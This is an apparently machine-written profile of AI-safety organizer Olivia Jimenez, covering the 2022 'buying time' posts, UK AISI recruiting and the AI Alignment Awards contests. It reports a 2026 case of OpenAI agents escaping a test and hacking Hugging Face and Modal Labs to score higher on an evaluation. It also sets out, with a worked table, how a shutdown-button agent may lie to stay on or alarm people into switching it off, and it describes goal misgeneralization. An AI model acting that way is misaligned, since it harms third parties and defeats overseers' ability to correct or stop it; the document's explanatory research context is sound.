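# Olivia Jimenez: the AI Alignment Awards, alignment field-building and AI policy

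## Jimenez's career, from student organizing to AI policy

Olivia Jimenez is communications manager at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, D.C. Before that she recruited staff for the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Earlier, she organized AI safety programs for students, and in 2022 and 2023 she and Akash Wasil ran the AI Alignment Awards, a pair of research contests aimed mainly at newcomers. Most of her work has been getting other people to work on the risks of AI, first students and later senior researchers whom the British government hoped to hire away from AI companies. Little of it was research. People who do this kind of work publish few papers, and its effects are hard to measure, which is much of the reason to look closely at her career.

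### Alignment and the people who work on it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding some behavior and discouraging other behavior, rather than writing goals into them directly, so they have to infer from a system's behavior what goals it has learned. A system that learns from people's approval may become helpful or only good at seeming helpful, and the two can look the same for a long time. The AI Alignment Awards organizers wrote in their contest notice that whether advanced AI turns out beneficial or catastrophic will depend on aligning it with desirable goals, "something researchers don't yet know how to do".

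Field-building is work that increases the number or skill of people in a research field, through courses, fellowships, contests and recruiting. It was expanding quickly when Jimenez took it up. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pays for AI safety work among other things, received about 35 applications a month in late 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023, according to its payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The fund made 327 grants in the 16 months the report covers. One grant, for $316,000, went to SERI MATS, an eight-week program that pairs would-be alignment researchers with established ones. Another paid for a retreat where the winners of an earlier alignment contest could meet professionals, on the theory that contest winners are unusually likely to contribute.

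Caleb Parikh, one of the fund's managers, recalled in the same report that when SERI MATS began, junior people had very few ways to try alignment research, and many found a mentor by cold email or at a conference. The program soon had many more qualified applicants than places, and the vast majority of its fellows spoke well of it. This is decent evidence of demand but weaker evidence of the program's effect on research, since people can enjoy a fellowship and then do something else. Nearly every program of this kind, including Jimenez's, has the same problem.

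Many of the recruits came through effective altruism, which the student group Columbia EA (2025) defines as "a global movement and intellectual framework for doing the most good". Its adherents compare causes by how much good an extra hour or dollar would do, which led many of them to AI. *Existential Risk Fellowships*, a page for a student program at Williams College, argues that engineered pandemics and rogue AI could end human civilization, and that few people work on either relative to how plausible the dangers are. University groups spread the idea, usually through reading groups and short discussion courses.

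### Columbia and the university programs

Jimenez took a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Columbia University, according to her IFP staff page, *Olivia Jimenez*. An Effective Altruism Forum account under the name Olivia, whose whole biography reads "Columbia EA Organizer", is almost certainly hers. Neither page gives a date for the degree or the organizing. In one of the account's three comments, she says she has more ideas at a whiteboard than in a document, seeks out a friend who disagrees when she wants to test a belief, and finds a collaborator when she wants to finish a project. The last habit shows in her public writing, most of which has co-authors.

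That summer, Columbia EA (2022) sought outside help with two remote eight-week AI safety courses, one based on reading and the other on projects. More than 50 people had applied, and the group did not have enough facilitators to teach them all, so it offered to pay outsiders for three to five hours of work a week. In the notice, Columbia EA thanked Rohan Subramani for co-running the courses but did not mention Jimenez. The notice therefore shows the scale of student organizing around her, but the courses cannot be counted among her projects.

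There is little public information about the programs Jimenez led. According to Center for AI Policy's short biography, *Olivia Jimenez*, she ran programs at leading universities in the United States and India to enlarge the field of AI safety research. The biography does not name the programs or universities, or give dates, budgets or numbers of students. Her profile on the networking site Happenstance, also titled *Olivia Jimenez*, credits her with founding AI fellowships and talent searches, which may be the same programs. Grant records might provide more detail, but 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees in this period asked not to have a public report, and many others appear in its list as "Anonymous".

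The Indian part of this work is the more unusual. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Parikh explained a grant for a workshop in Japan by writing that he knew of very little AI safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia. His examples were Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and he may have known less about India. Still, if an active funder in the field saw so little outreach across the continent, a program at leading Indian universities would have reached students whom few others were trying to reach. No published figure shows whether any of them went on to work in AI safety.

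The dates are more certain from 2022 onward. That year Jimenez, Wasil and Thomas Larsen wrote a series of posts arguing that more people should work on buying time for alignment research, and Jimenez and Wasil opened the contests. The contests ended in July 2023, when *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Orpheus16 and Olive Branch, 2023) announced the results. Olive Branch is presumably Jimenez's pen name.

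### The Center for AI Policy

Her next documented affiliation is with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that campaigned for the US government to require safety testing of advanced AI. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, had spent more than a decade as a product safety litigator and a compliance counselor to nonprofits, and the center's proposals somewhat resemble product safety law. In March 2025 the center wrote to the White House budget office in support of testing AI before agencies buy it. The following month it published a model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which would set testing requirements for the most advanced systems. Both appear on the center's page *Jason Green-Lowe*.

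Jimenez seems to have sat on the board, but the evidence is thin. The web address of her biography contains "bod", for board of directors, while the text mentions no title. Nonprofit board members normally oversee management and money rather than draft bills, so confirming her seat would do little to clarify her part in the campaign. Happenstance also lists "chief of staff" and "policy analyst" among her past jobs, but it names no employer for either, and nothing connects them to the center.

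The biography credits her with experience of AI policy "in industry and in government", so it dates from after she began working for a government, and her board seat may have overlapped with her time at AISI. The company that "industry" refers to is unknown. The center appears to be inactive. The April 2025 bill is first in the list of publications beside Green-Lowe's name, and it is unknown whether or how the organization ended.

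### Headhunting for the AI Security Institute

According to IFP, Jimenez led special projects and headhunting at AISI in London. The British government launched the institute at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in 2023, building on an earlier body called the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, a careers page from the AI Security Institute, the government wanted technical expertise about AI "in the heart of government". The staff examine new models, some before release, and advise ministers on what the models could do if people misused them or lost control of them. AISI had a particular need for headhunting because people who know how to do this work tend to be employed by the companies that build the models.

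The institute's remit has since moved toward security. In February 2025, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), he told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also needs expertise on hand when something goes wrong. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of September 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister about an incident that July in which several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government that relied on OpenAI alone to explain the incident would be poorly placed to judge the explanation.

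Pay made recruiting harder. The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025), an advertisement for a new head of research, offered between £105,000 and £145,000 a year. AI companies pay senior researchers far more, so a recruiter's best arguments had to be about the work. The institute partly made up for the difference with a "technical talent allowance" on top of civil service pay, and it could sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality.

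*Why I joined AISI* gives the arguments that persuaded one such recruit, Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the institute in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. Irving wrote that progress on safety was too slow compared with progress in AI itself, that market forces pushed even well-meaning companies toward speed, and that governments could help them coordinate on caution. Irving also thought one more senior researcher would matter more near policy than inside a company, because so few had gone there, and all but one of the many people Irving consulted agreed. Irving was also personally uneasy that safety work at a company speeds up AI. The essay is partly an advertisement, since it closes by inviting readers to apply, and people who had refused the institute would give a different account. Jimenez's start date is not public, and there is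 no sign that she recruited Irving.

The largest claim about her work there comes from Happenstance, which says she led the headhunting team, helped attract senior researchers from top AI companies, and helped the institute grow from 50 to 250 staff. Reports from the institute's own people fit the claim about senior researchers. In June 2025 Kimberly Mai (2025), a researcher there, wrote in *Research Scientist / Engineer opportunity in UK AISI's Criminal Misuse team* that it had about 70 technical staff, many of them from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. An undated description by the AI Security Institute gives a figure of more than 100. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

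A total headcount of 250 is possible, since both official figures leave out the policy, operations and strategy teams, but neither confirms it. Only Happenstance gives the starting figure of 50. Without the dates of Jimenez's employment, it is impossible to tell how much of any growth happened while she was there. She would in any case share the credit with the managers who chose whom to hire, the ministers who provided the money, and colleagues like Irving who made the case in public.

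Even with 250 people, the institute would be small next to the industry it monitors. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports the view of Wallich, a fellowship manager, that safety staffing at public institutions does not keep pace with private AI development. Hiring is one response to this gap, and the institute also funds alignment research by people who keep their university posts. In one project it supports, according to the AI Security Institute, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of rules, incentives and information to the control of advanced AI. This is government-funded field-building, though nothing ties Jimenez to the program.

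### The Institute for Progress

Jimenez then moved to Washington, where she is communications manager at IFP. Her job is to get the institute's work to people who can act on it. Her staff page has no start date and lists no articles under her name, which is fairly common for people who promote others' writing. In a March 2025 submission to the federal government, IFP (2025) describes itself as a non-partisan think tank for innovation policy that works to "accelerate and shape the direction of scientific, technological, and industrial progress". The submission offered ideas for the government's AI action plan and started from the hope that AI would bring a new age of discovery and growth.

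She also works with IFP's emerging technology team on AI state capacity, meaning a government's ability to understand and act on AI. A government with more of this capacity can employ people to test AI systems instead of relying on companies' claims about them, write rules that engineers recognize as sensible, and buy AI for its own use without being misled. AISI is one of the better-known attempts to build that capacity, and Jimenez worked there on staffing, the hardest part to supply, before joining IFP. Her contributions to the American effort do not yet appear in print.

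The evidence does not suggest that Jimenez changed her mind when she went from posting about delaying AI to working at IFP, an organization that favors faster progress. IFP's mission statement includes "shape" as well as "accelerate" and covers much besides frontier AI, and an employee's views are her own. The closest thing to a personal statement from her on the trade-off between speed and extinction risk is an undated comment from the Olivia account, on a post about alignment plans that suggested aiming for a 1% risk of extinction. Halfway through reading the post, she wrote that she was "totally unconvinced" that curing diseases faster and the other benefits of moving quickly could justify a 1% chance of humanity having no future. She also thanked the author and said she expected the post to be useful.

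## The 2022 argument for buying time

Jimenez's opposition to hurrying AI goes back at least to November 5, 2022, when Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that many alignment researchers should stop doing alignment research. They made the argument in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name of Wasil's account. Until a few months earlier, the three had encouraged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core of the alignment problem. They now thought many of these people would do more good by "buying time", meaning work that delays very capable AI or makes its developers more cautious, so that alignment research has longer to succeed. *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022), a list of concrete projects, followed a week later.

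Larsen and colleagues guessed that about 20% of alignment researchers were already buying time and recommended raising that to 40–60%. Among community-builders, who recruit and train new researchers, they wanted the share to rise from about 10% to 20–40%. This advice applied to Jimenez and Wasil, who were community-builders themselves.

The argument assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, will probably arrive in 5 to 15 years (2027 to 2037). It also assumes that alignment is hard and that current approaches will probably fail. Someone who expects AGI in 2080, or expects alignment to be easy, has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

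### Why delay might beat research

The simplest of their four reasons was that someone who delays AGI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year to work, while a researcher who works for a year adds only one person's output. One forum reader, Emrik, wrote that no single sentence had ever changed their mind so much or so fast, then added an update saying their enthusiasm had cooled.

Larsen and colleagues also thought time gained shortly before AGI was worth more than time gained earlier. Suppose a company is about to release a model that would soon lead to AGI, an evaluation catches the model misbehaving, and the company stops and warns its competitors. The delay comes when the field has the most researchers and understands the problem best. Researchers can see what kind of system they have to align, and they can use nearly-AGI systems as assistants, which Larsen and colleagues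 thought might make a year of work 5 to 10 times as valuable as a year in 2022. If companies instead published fewer of their discoveries, AGI would also arrive later, but researchers wouldn't have those last two advantages during the extra time.

Their third reason, on which most of the argument rests, was comparative advantage. They believed alignment research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce most of the value, and found it plausible that the best researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. They thought a typical SERI MATS fellow could write a paper demonstrating a known danger, or organize a good meeting between safety researchers and an AI company, but would not invent a new research agenda. They wanted people with promising ideas to stay in research. The people they most wanted to move to buying time were those who had tried for a long time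 to find such ideas and had not found any.

Finally, they expected side benefits. Developers who took the danger seriously might trust one another more, move staff into safety work, and accept an alignment tax, the extra cost of building a system safely. They might also decide against releasing a dangerous model, and the authors conceded that for evaluations this benefit could matter more than the delay.

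### How much delay would make up for the lost research

In a footnote, Larsen and colleagues estimated that an hour of a researcher's time would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. They were still revising the calculation and did not show it.

Suppose 90 of 300 equally productive researchers leave research for ten years (these numbers are illustrative, not theirs). The field loses 900 researcher-years, which the remaining 210 people would need about 4.3 extra years to make up. To offset the loss, each person who left would have to delay AGI by about 17 days.

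Suppose the 90 would have produced only 5% of the field's output. The others could make that up in about half a year, or about two days per person who left. In general, if the people who leave would have produced a share *s* of all research over *T* years, the delay needed to break even is *sT*/(1 − *s*).

So the argument depends heavily on the claim that a few researchers do most of the valuable work, and on being able to identify them. The authors thought it fairly easy to spot the top 10–20% of junior researchers but extremely hard to tell who within the top 10% would turn out to be exceptional. If one of the 90 would have been 100 times as productive as each of the others, losing that person would reduce output more than losing the other 89 together.

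If each extra year near the end were worth five ordinary ones, the 4.3 years would shrink to about ten months. Without some such adjustment, the footnote's estimate is hard to believe on a large scale, because even 1.5 hours gained per hour spent implies a delay of more than six years when applied to all 90 equally productive researchers. The estimate is more plausible for the first few people who switch.

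### The proposed projects

Most of the projects in *Ways to buy time* aimed to change minds inside AI companies. One was direct outreach to the people building the most advanced systems, through talks, retreats and private conversations. According to Larsen and colleagues, Jimenez and Wasil had recently run a one-day strategy retreat that included a few people from AI companies. The retreat is one of the few events from this period that a public source connects to Jimenez by name.

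Another was dangerous-capability evaluations, tests of whether a model could do serious harm and whether it would try. The main example was a project that Beth Barnes led at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In a hypothetical case, a cautious company called "Magma" would ask ARC to test a model before release. If the test showed that the model deceived people or had learned the wrong goals, Magma would delay the release and work with ARC on a fix.

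They also wanted papers that tested safety arguments on real systems. Theorists had long warned that a trained system might keep its abilities in a new setting but pursue a goal its designers never intended. A recent paper had shown this problem, called goal misgeneralization, in small trained agents. The authors expected results like these to persuade engineers who found the philosophical arguments too vague. They thought contests could also help persuade them, and mentioned that they were about to launch the AI Alignment Awards.

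The authors thought one or two highly competent teams could run all the useful coordination events, while more than five could work on demonstrating alignment failures. Most of the people who moved would therefore still have been doing technical work, which makes the proposed shift less alarming than it looks from the percentages. The shift would also have been smaller because, as several commenters observed, much existing safety research already counted as buying time under so broad a definition.

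Governments hardly appear in either post. Larsen and colleagues admitted that they had little experience with AI governance and even less with government, though Jimenez later went to work for a government. A commenter, Mau, pointed out that antitrust law might forbid some of the agreements the group hoped AI companies would make, and that governments could change how they enforce it. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the copy that Akash posted, was harsher, writing that the group had reinvented AI governance under another name, apparently without learning what people in that field already thought. Kulveit added that anyone the post persuaded to switch was probably a poor fit for the work. That seems too strong, since a person can be good at running experiments and new to strategy, but the criticism of the group's preparation was fair.

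### Bad arguments and faster AI

The most detailed criticism came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the first post appeared. Habryka thought buying time might be the best use of his own career but expected the world to get much worse if many people took the advice. He argued that a community that spends its days persuading others is tempted to exaggerate and loses the habit of thinking honestly about hard questions. He thought young people would be especially vulnerable if they spent their first years in the field this way.

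Habryka also thought much of this work would speed up AI development, because people who hear that AGI will be enormously powerful often want to help build it. In his view, talented safety advocates who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mostly helped them build AGI sooner. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, later gave the example of Elon Musk, who became worried about AI, decided that the problem was too little public access to it, and helped found OpenAI. One reader called the example cherry-picked and asked about Dustin Moskovitz, another billionaire who took up the cause. Two examples do not settle the matter, but the OpenAI case shows that raising alarm can backfire on a very large scale.

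*Ways to buy time* agreed with many of Habryka's concerns and said that people should understand them deeply before doing this work. It added that anyone who tried it should be able to notice when the work was speeding up AGI or damaging their own judgment. This is sensible advice, but people whose judgment is getting worse are badly placed to notice, and *Ways to buy time* did not lower the recommended percentages.

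In a comment on the sequel by Orpheus16 and colleagues, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, reported asking at least 19 people to make a case for working on alignment. Only two gave one that Shah did not consider clearly flawed. A common failure was having no good answer to the point that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, already seemed to do what its users wanted whenever it could. Shah concluded that large-scale outreach would spread a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs", and that safety teams inside AI companies should carry out the better proposals.

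Shah chose the people and judged the answers, so this was not a controlled experiment. Another commenter replied that a researcher could learn to make the case in one to three months. Still, the result weakens the comparative-advantage argument, which depends on ordinary researchers being reasonably good at explaining the danger. It has less bearing on the proposals for evaluations and technical papers.

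### 300 against 30,000

Linch, another forum commenter, objected that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people working to make AI more capable. Slowing the larger group should therefore be about 100 times harder than adding to the work of the smaller one, so a researcher would need an enormous advantage at buying time to justify switching.

Emrik answered that the 30,000 cancel out, because they reduce the chance of success for both kinds of work. The comparison depends instead on the number of alignment researchers. An average member of a field of 300 contributes about 0.3% of its research, so buying time is as useful as research if that person delays AGI by 0.3% of the time they spend on it, or about 12 days over ten years.

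Emrik's arithmetic is right, but it does not answer the objection. If AI progress depends on how many people work on it, slowing it by 0.3% means canceling out the work of about 100 of the 30,000, which is the same ratio Linch gave. Linch also replied that companies might gladly adopt a cheap alignment method, whereas delay is against the interests of everyone with a stake in building AGI, so persuasion gets harder as their number grows. Emrik agreed but noted that a larger field also has more people whom good arguments could reach.

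Buying time can beat these odds only where a few people control what many others do. If one company's leaders postponed a model, they might hold back hundreds of engineers at once. The odds also improve if the people who switch were contributing little research. Max Clarke, a third commenter, guessed that only about 30 of the 300 were really advancing alignment. If so, the other 270 would give up very little by trying something else.

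### Less careful developers, and whom to persuade

Larsen thought the strongest argument against buying time was that if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic slowed down, a developer that cared less about safety could reach AGI first. The authors' best guess was that the leading companies were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors, and they hoped that practices such as outside audits would spread to newcomers. They also thought most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment, so they would accept a somewhat lower chance that the first developer to reach AGI would use a solution in exchange for a higher chance that one existed.

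A six-month lead allows only a short delay. In the illustration above, it would roughly cover the delay needed if the departing researchers had been producing 5% of the field's output, but it would fall far short of the 4.3 years needed if everyone were equally productive. Any longer delay would require slowing the whole industry, through agreement among competitors or government action. The authors favored measures that would slow everyone, but in 2022 they had no detailed plan for getting them adopted.

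In a later discussion with Larsen, Wentworth tried to make the idea more precise. Wasil moderated, and Jimenez reviewed the transcript. Wentworth said the posts gave the impression of people running around spreading the word about AI risk, but that about 80% of the value lay in working out which people needed to make which decisions, and then talking to those people. Larsen agreed but still thought it worthwhile to persuade ordinary employees. In Larsen's example, an OpenAI engineer sees a model's abilities rise sharply during training, stops the run and tells the company's leaders, who warn DeepMind. Both companies then pause and use their existing AI to work on alignment.

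Wentworth doubted that organizations behave this well. He argued that once a company has more than about 100 people, employees do what gets them promoted, whatever they privately believe. If a model has to pass a safety evaluation before release, the staff have a strong incentive to build models that pass it, even if the models remain dangerous. Larsen added that the problem would be worse with several companies, since no one would know enough about all of them to notice the cheating. Wentworth said a promise not to publish new capabilities would be easier to check, because any violation would be public. This was probably the most useful exchange about the posts, because it focused on decisions an outsider could observe rather than a general hope that companies would become more concerned.

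### Jimenez on a 1% risk

The posts give the joint views of three people. In her clearest signed comment on the subject, from the Olivia account, Jimenez rejected a 1% risk of extinction as a target. She was almost certainly replying to *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (Buck, 2023), by the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, since she quotes the title and a sentence from the text. Shlegeris published it on June 7, 2023, so she wrote the comment at least seven months after the first post on buying time.

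Shlegeris had given a talk describing a plan for aligning very powerful AI, then added a preface regretting how casually it had treated the danger. Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% if companies followed such a plan within ten years, called that unacceptable, and suggested aiming for about 1%. Jimenez thought even 1% was too high. She also disliked the post's title, which sounded to her like a prediction of what companies would do, although the post described Shlegeris's favorite plan.

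The two were closer than her comment suggests. Shlegeris's 1% was the chance of a takeover, which would not necessarily kill everyone, and he meant the figure as an improvement on 10%. He also wrote that getting AGI a decade sooner was not worth a massive risk. In that preface, one of the main ways to reduce the danger was to "go slower at the end" and automate research over ten years, when companies might otherwise rush through it in one. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez had argued for the same kind of delay.

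### The proposals in 2026

Four years later, AI companies and their employees have taken up some of these ideas, though there is no evidence that the posts were the reason. Others were making similar arguments at the time. Less than seven weeks after the first post, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, separately argued for considering not building dangerous systems at all.

Evaluations have advanced the most. Barnes's project left ARC and became an independent nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). The team's six members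 work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Evaluators who are given access to evidence may not be able to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. People who want to slow AI down should take that reason seriously, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment.

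OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026). One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people to work inside the company for four months, with limits on what they may see, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

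The 2022 scenario also required a company to stop when a test went badly. Something similar happened by accident with the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The evaluation exposed dangerous behavior and a delay followed, but only after the agents had harmed other companies.

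A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, AI company employees published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (text reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

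The signers explained that competition makes it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone, a problem Larsen had worried about. In 2022 the authors had hoped that meetings and growing trust between AI companies would solve much of this problem. The employees instead asked the US government to support an international effort.

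## How the AI Alignment Awards worked

The AI Alignment Awards appear to have begun as a talent search. In *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, an undated post, Wasil wrote that he and Jimenez wanted a version of the alignment problem that bright high school and college students could understand without training in machine learning. They liked a puzzle from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about how to get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. A good answer has to explain how to point a capable system at a chosen goal and how to make it stop. But they worried contestants would get sidetracked by molecular biology, and that hardly any answer short of solving alignment would impress a judge.

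The contests they announced in November 2022 were instead about two separate questions, each based on a published paper. The questions cover roughly the same two difficulties but don't use the strawberry example.

### Goal misgeneralization and the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

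The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as before. It had apparently learned to go right, which earned the same reward in training as going for the coin. The scoring had no mistakes. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization like this from the more familiar failure in which a system stops working in a new setting. A competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause.

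This case had an easy fix. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Both fixes depend on knowing in advance that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level. The developers of a system trained on millions of varied tasks could not list every such coincidence, so the contest's organizers asked for more general ways to prevent the problem, detect it or predict when it would occur.

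After the contests ended, researchers made more progress without giving the agent new rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that turns back for a coin it has passed. The agent never received a reward in the altered levels but could still learn from them, whereas developers may not have examples of the situations that matter most.

### The shutdown button

The other contest was about the shutdown problem: how to design a capable agent that is useful but neither resists nor seeks being switched off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studthe problem in a simple model where an agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent always chooses the action with the highest expected score. If the score depends only on the agent's task, being switched off will almost always lower it, so the agent has reason to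 disable the button or mislead the programmers.

One remedy is to give the agent points for shutting down when someone presses the button. The hard part is deciding how many. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 10 points and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button (these numbers are illustrative, not from the paper). At a cost of 1 point from its task, the agent can reassure the programmers with a lie, which cuts the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Its expected scores are then:

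| Points for shutting down | Work honestly | Lie to prevent a press | Alarm people to cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | **14.4** |

If the reward for being switched off is too low, the agent lies to stay on, and if it is too high, the agent frightens its programmers into switching it off, perhaps by doing something harmful. Soares and colleagues proved that, for manipulation of this kind in general, a low enough reward makes it worthwhile for the agent to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and a high enough one makes it worthwhile to get the button pressed.

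In the example, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 points keeps the agent honest. That range shrinks as manipulation gets easier. An agent that could fool people with almost no effort would be safe only if the reward almost exactly matched what it could get by staying on. It would then be indifferent to whether anyone pressed the button, so it would have no reason to repair the button or to give one to any new AI it builds. Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to build only successors that also obey shutdown commands, but they found no design that met this and their other requirements.

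They also rejected simply penalizing deception, because a penalty would give the agent a reason to look for kinds of manipulation that the definition of deception didn't cover. They compared this to adding a refrigerating element to fix a toaster that burns bread.

### Entries, prizes and judges

*Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, posted from Wasil's account, listed three aims: to find people who could become good alignment researchers, to make the two problems better known, and to make progress on them. Anyone could enter, including people already working on alignment, but the "main target audience" was people who had never done such research. The organizers did not expect newcomers to solve either problem. They knew of only a handful of serious attempts, and thought working on the questions would teach people to think like alignment researchers.

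The contests therefore accepted partial progress. An entrant could describe a new example of goal misgeneralization, such as an agent that was meant to care only about the next ten steps but learned to plan further ahead. In the shutdown contest, an entrant could define the problem more precisely or find a new obstacle. Anyone who proposed a solution had to explain how it dealt with the difficulties described in the 2015 paper and how it might fail. This let judges assess a beginner's reasoning even when the proposal was weak.

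Entries were limited to 500 words so that people could get feedback before spending weeks on proofs or experiments. The organizers planned to ask many of the promising entrants for longer versions. They advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but expected most to be between $1,000 and $20,000, with more only for exceptional work. They extended the original deadline of March 1, 2023, to May 1.

At launch, the contest site also carried outdated official rules, with a 1,000-word limit and a December 1 deadline. A commenter named Lawrence noticed the conflict, and the organizers replaced the document. The old version suggests what they had once considered. Every entry that passed a first round would have received at least $1,000, up to a total of $500,000, and half the marks would have been for explaining how a proposal addressed a core problem or otherwise advanced the field. These terms may not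 have applied to the actual contests.

The four named judges were Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI; Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student at Cambridge; Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and John Wentworth. All four had also advised on the contests, and Langosco and Soares were lead authors on the papers behind the two questions. If there were many entries, undergraduates and graduate students working on alignment would screen them first and pass the better ones to the judges. The contests drew 118 entries, according to Orpheus16 and Olive Branch, but it is unclear how much of the screening the students did.

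The funding is also partly unclear. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $75,000 over a year and a half for a contest about the shutdown problem. Its description of the grant does not mention goal misgeneralization, and no second grant is publicly known. The sum is less than a single top prize, but Open Philanthropy updated the figure in January 2024, six months after the results, so the organizers may have had a different amount at launch. The two contests awarded a total of $66,000 in prizes, which the grant could have covered if its terms allowed.

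### How the contests looked to researchers

Jan, a commenter from a research lab, liked the choice of problems but thought the judging panel would look "very weird" to people in machine learning. By Jan's quick count, only one of the four judges, Langosco, had a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference, and he had just one. Jan expected outsiders to conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but could not find one senior researcher willing to take its ideas seriously.

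Sam Bowman, who was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed. He expected the judging to be fair but thought that large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. Any harm to the field's reputation could offset much of the benefit from good entries.

Wasil wrote the organizers' reply, since it appears in *All of Orpheus16's Comments + Replies*, a list of comments from his account. He said they had picked judges who had thought hard about these two problems, which few people had done. He added that several machine learning researchers had given feedback before the launch, that none had called the contest extremely weird, and that established researchers were not the main audience. He agreed that precise scoring and a more diverse panel would be better, other things being equal, but thought researchers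 had not yet defined the problems well enough for precise scoring.

The last point is persuasive. A contest that accepts better definitions of a problem cannot use a scoring formula that depends on a settled definition. The point about the audience is weaker, because a graduate student new to alignment may well ask a supervisor whether a contest is worth entering. Jan guessed that more than 60% of the people in the lab would react badly if they looked at the judges, but said the problem seemed fairly easy to fix. One or two well-known academics on the panel would probably have helped, and Wasil did invite suggestions for more judges.

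Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had reached a similar view in a study written in early fall 2022. It recommended that respected machine learning figures endorse any major alignment prize, and warned that a vague or frivolous-looking contest could damage the field's reputation. The study shows that the risk was foreseeable, but it only modestly supports Jan and Bowman, because it concerned prizes of tens of millions of dollars or more and its author had spent about 16 hours on it.

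### Was the shutdown problem already solved?

A corrigibility researcher commenting as Koen raised the most substantial objection to the shutdown contest. This is almost certainly Koen Holtman, since Koen says he wrote *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, which is Holtman's paper. Holtman was glad to see more people drawn to a neglected subject but thought that 500-word entries made this an essay contest, and that calling it research might offend researchers. Wasil, posting as Akash, explained that the short entry was often only a first step. Holtman said this made the contest look less weird and advised explaining it clearly on the contest's home page.

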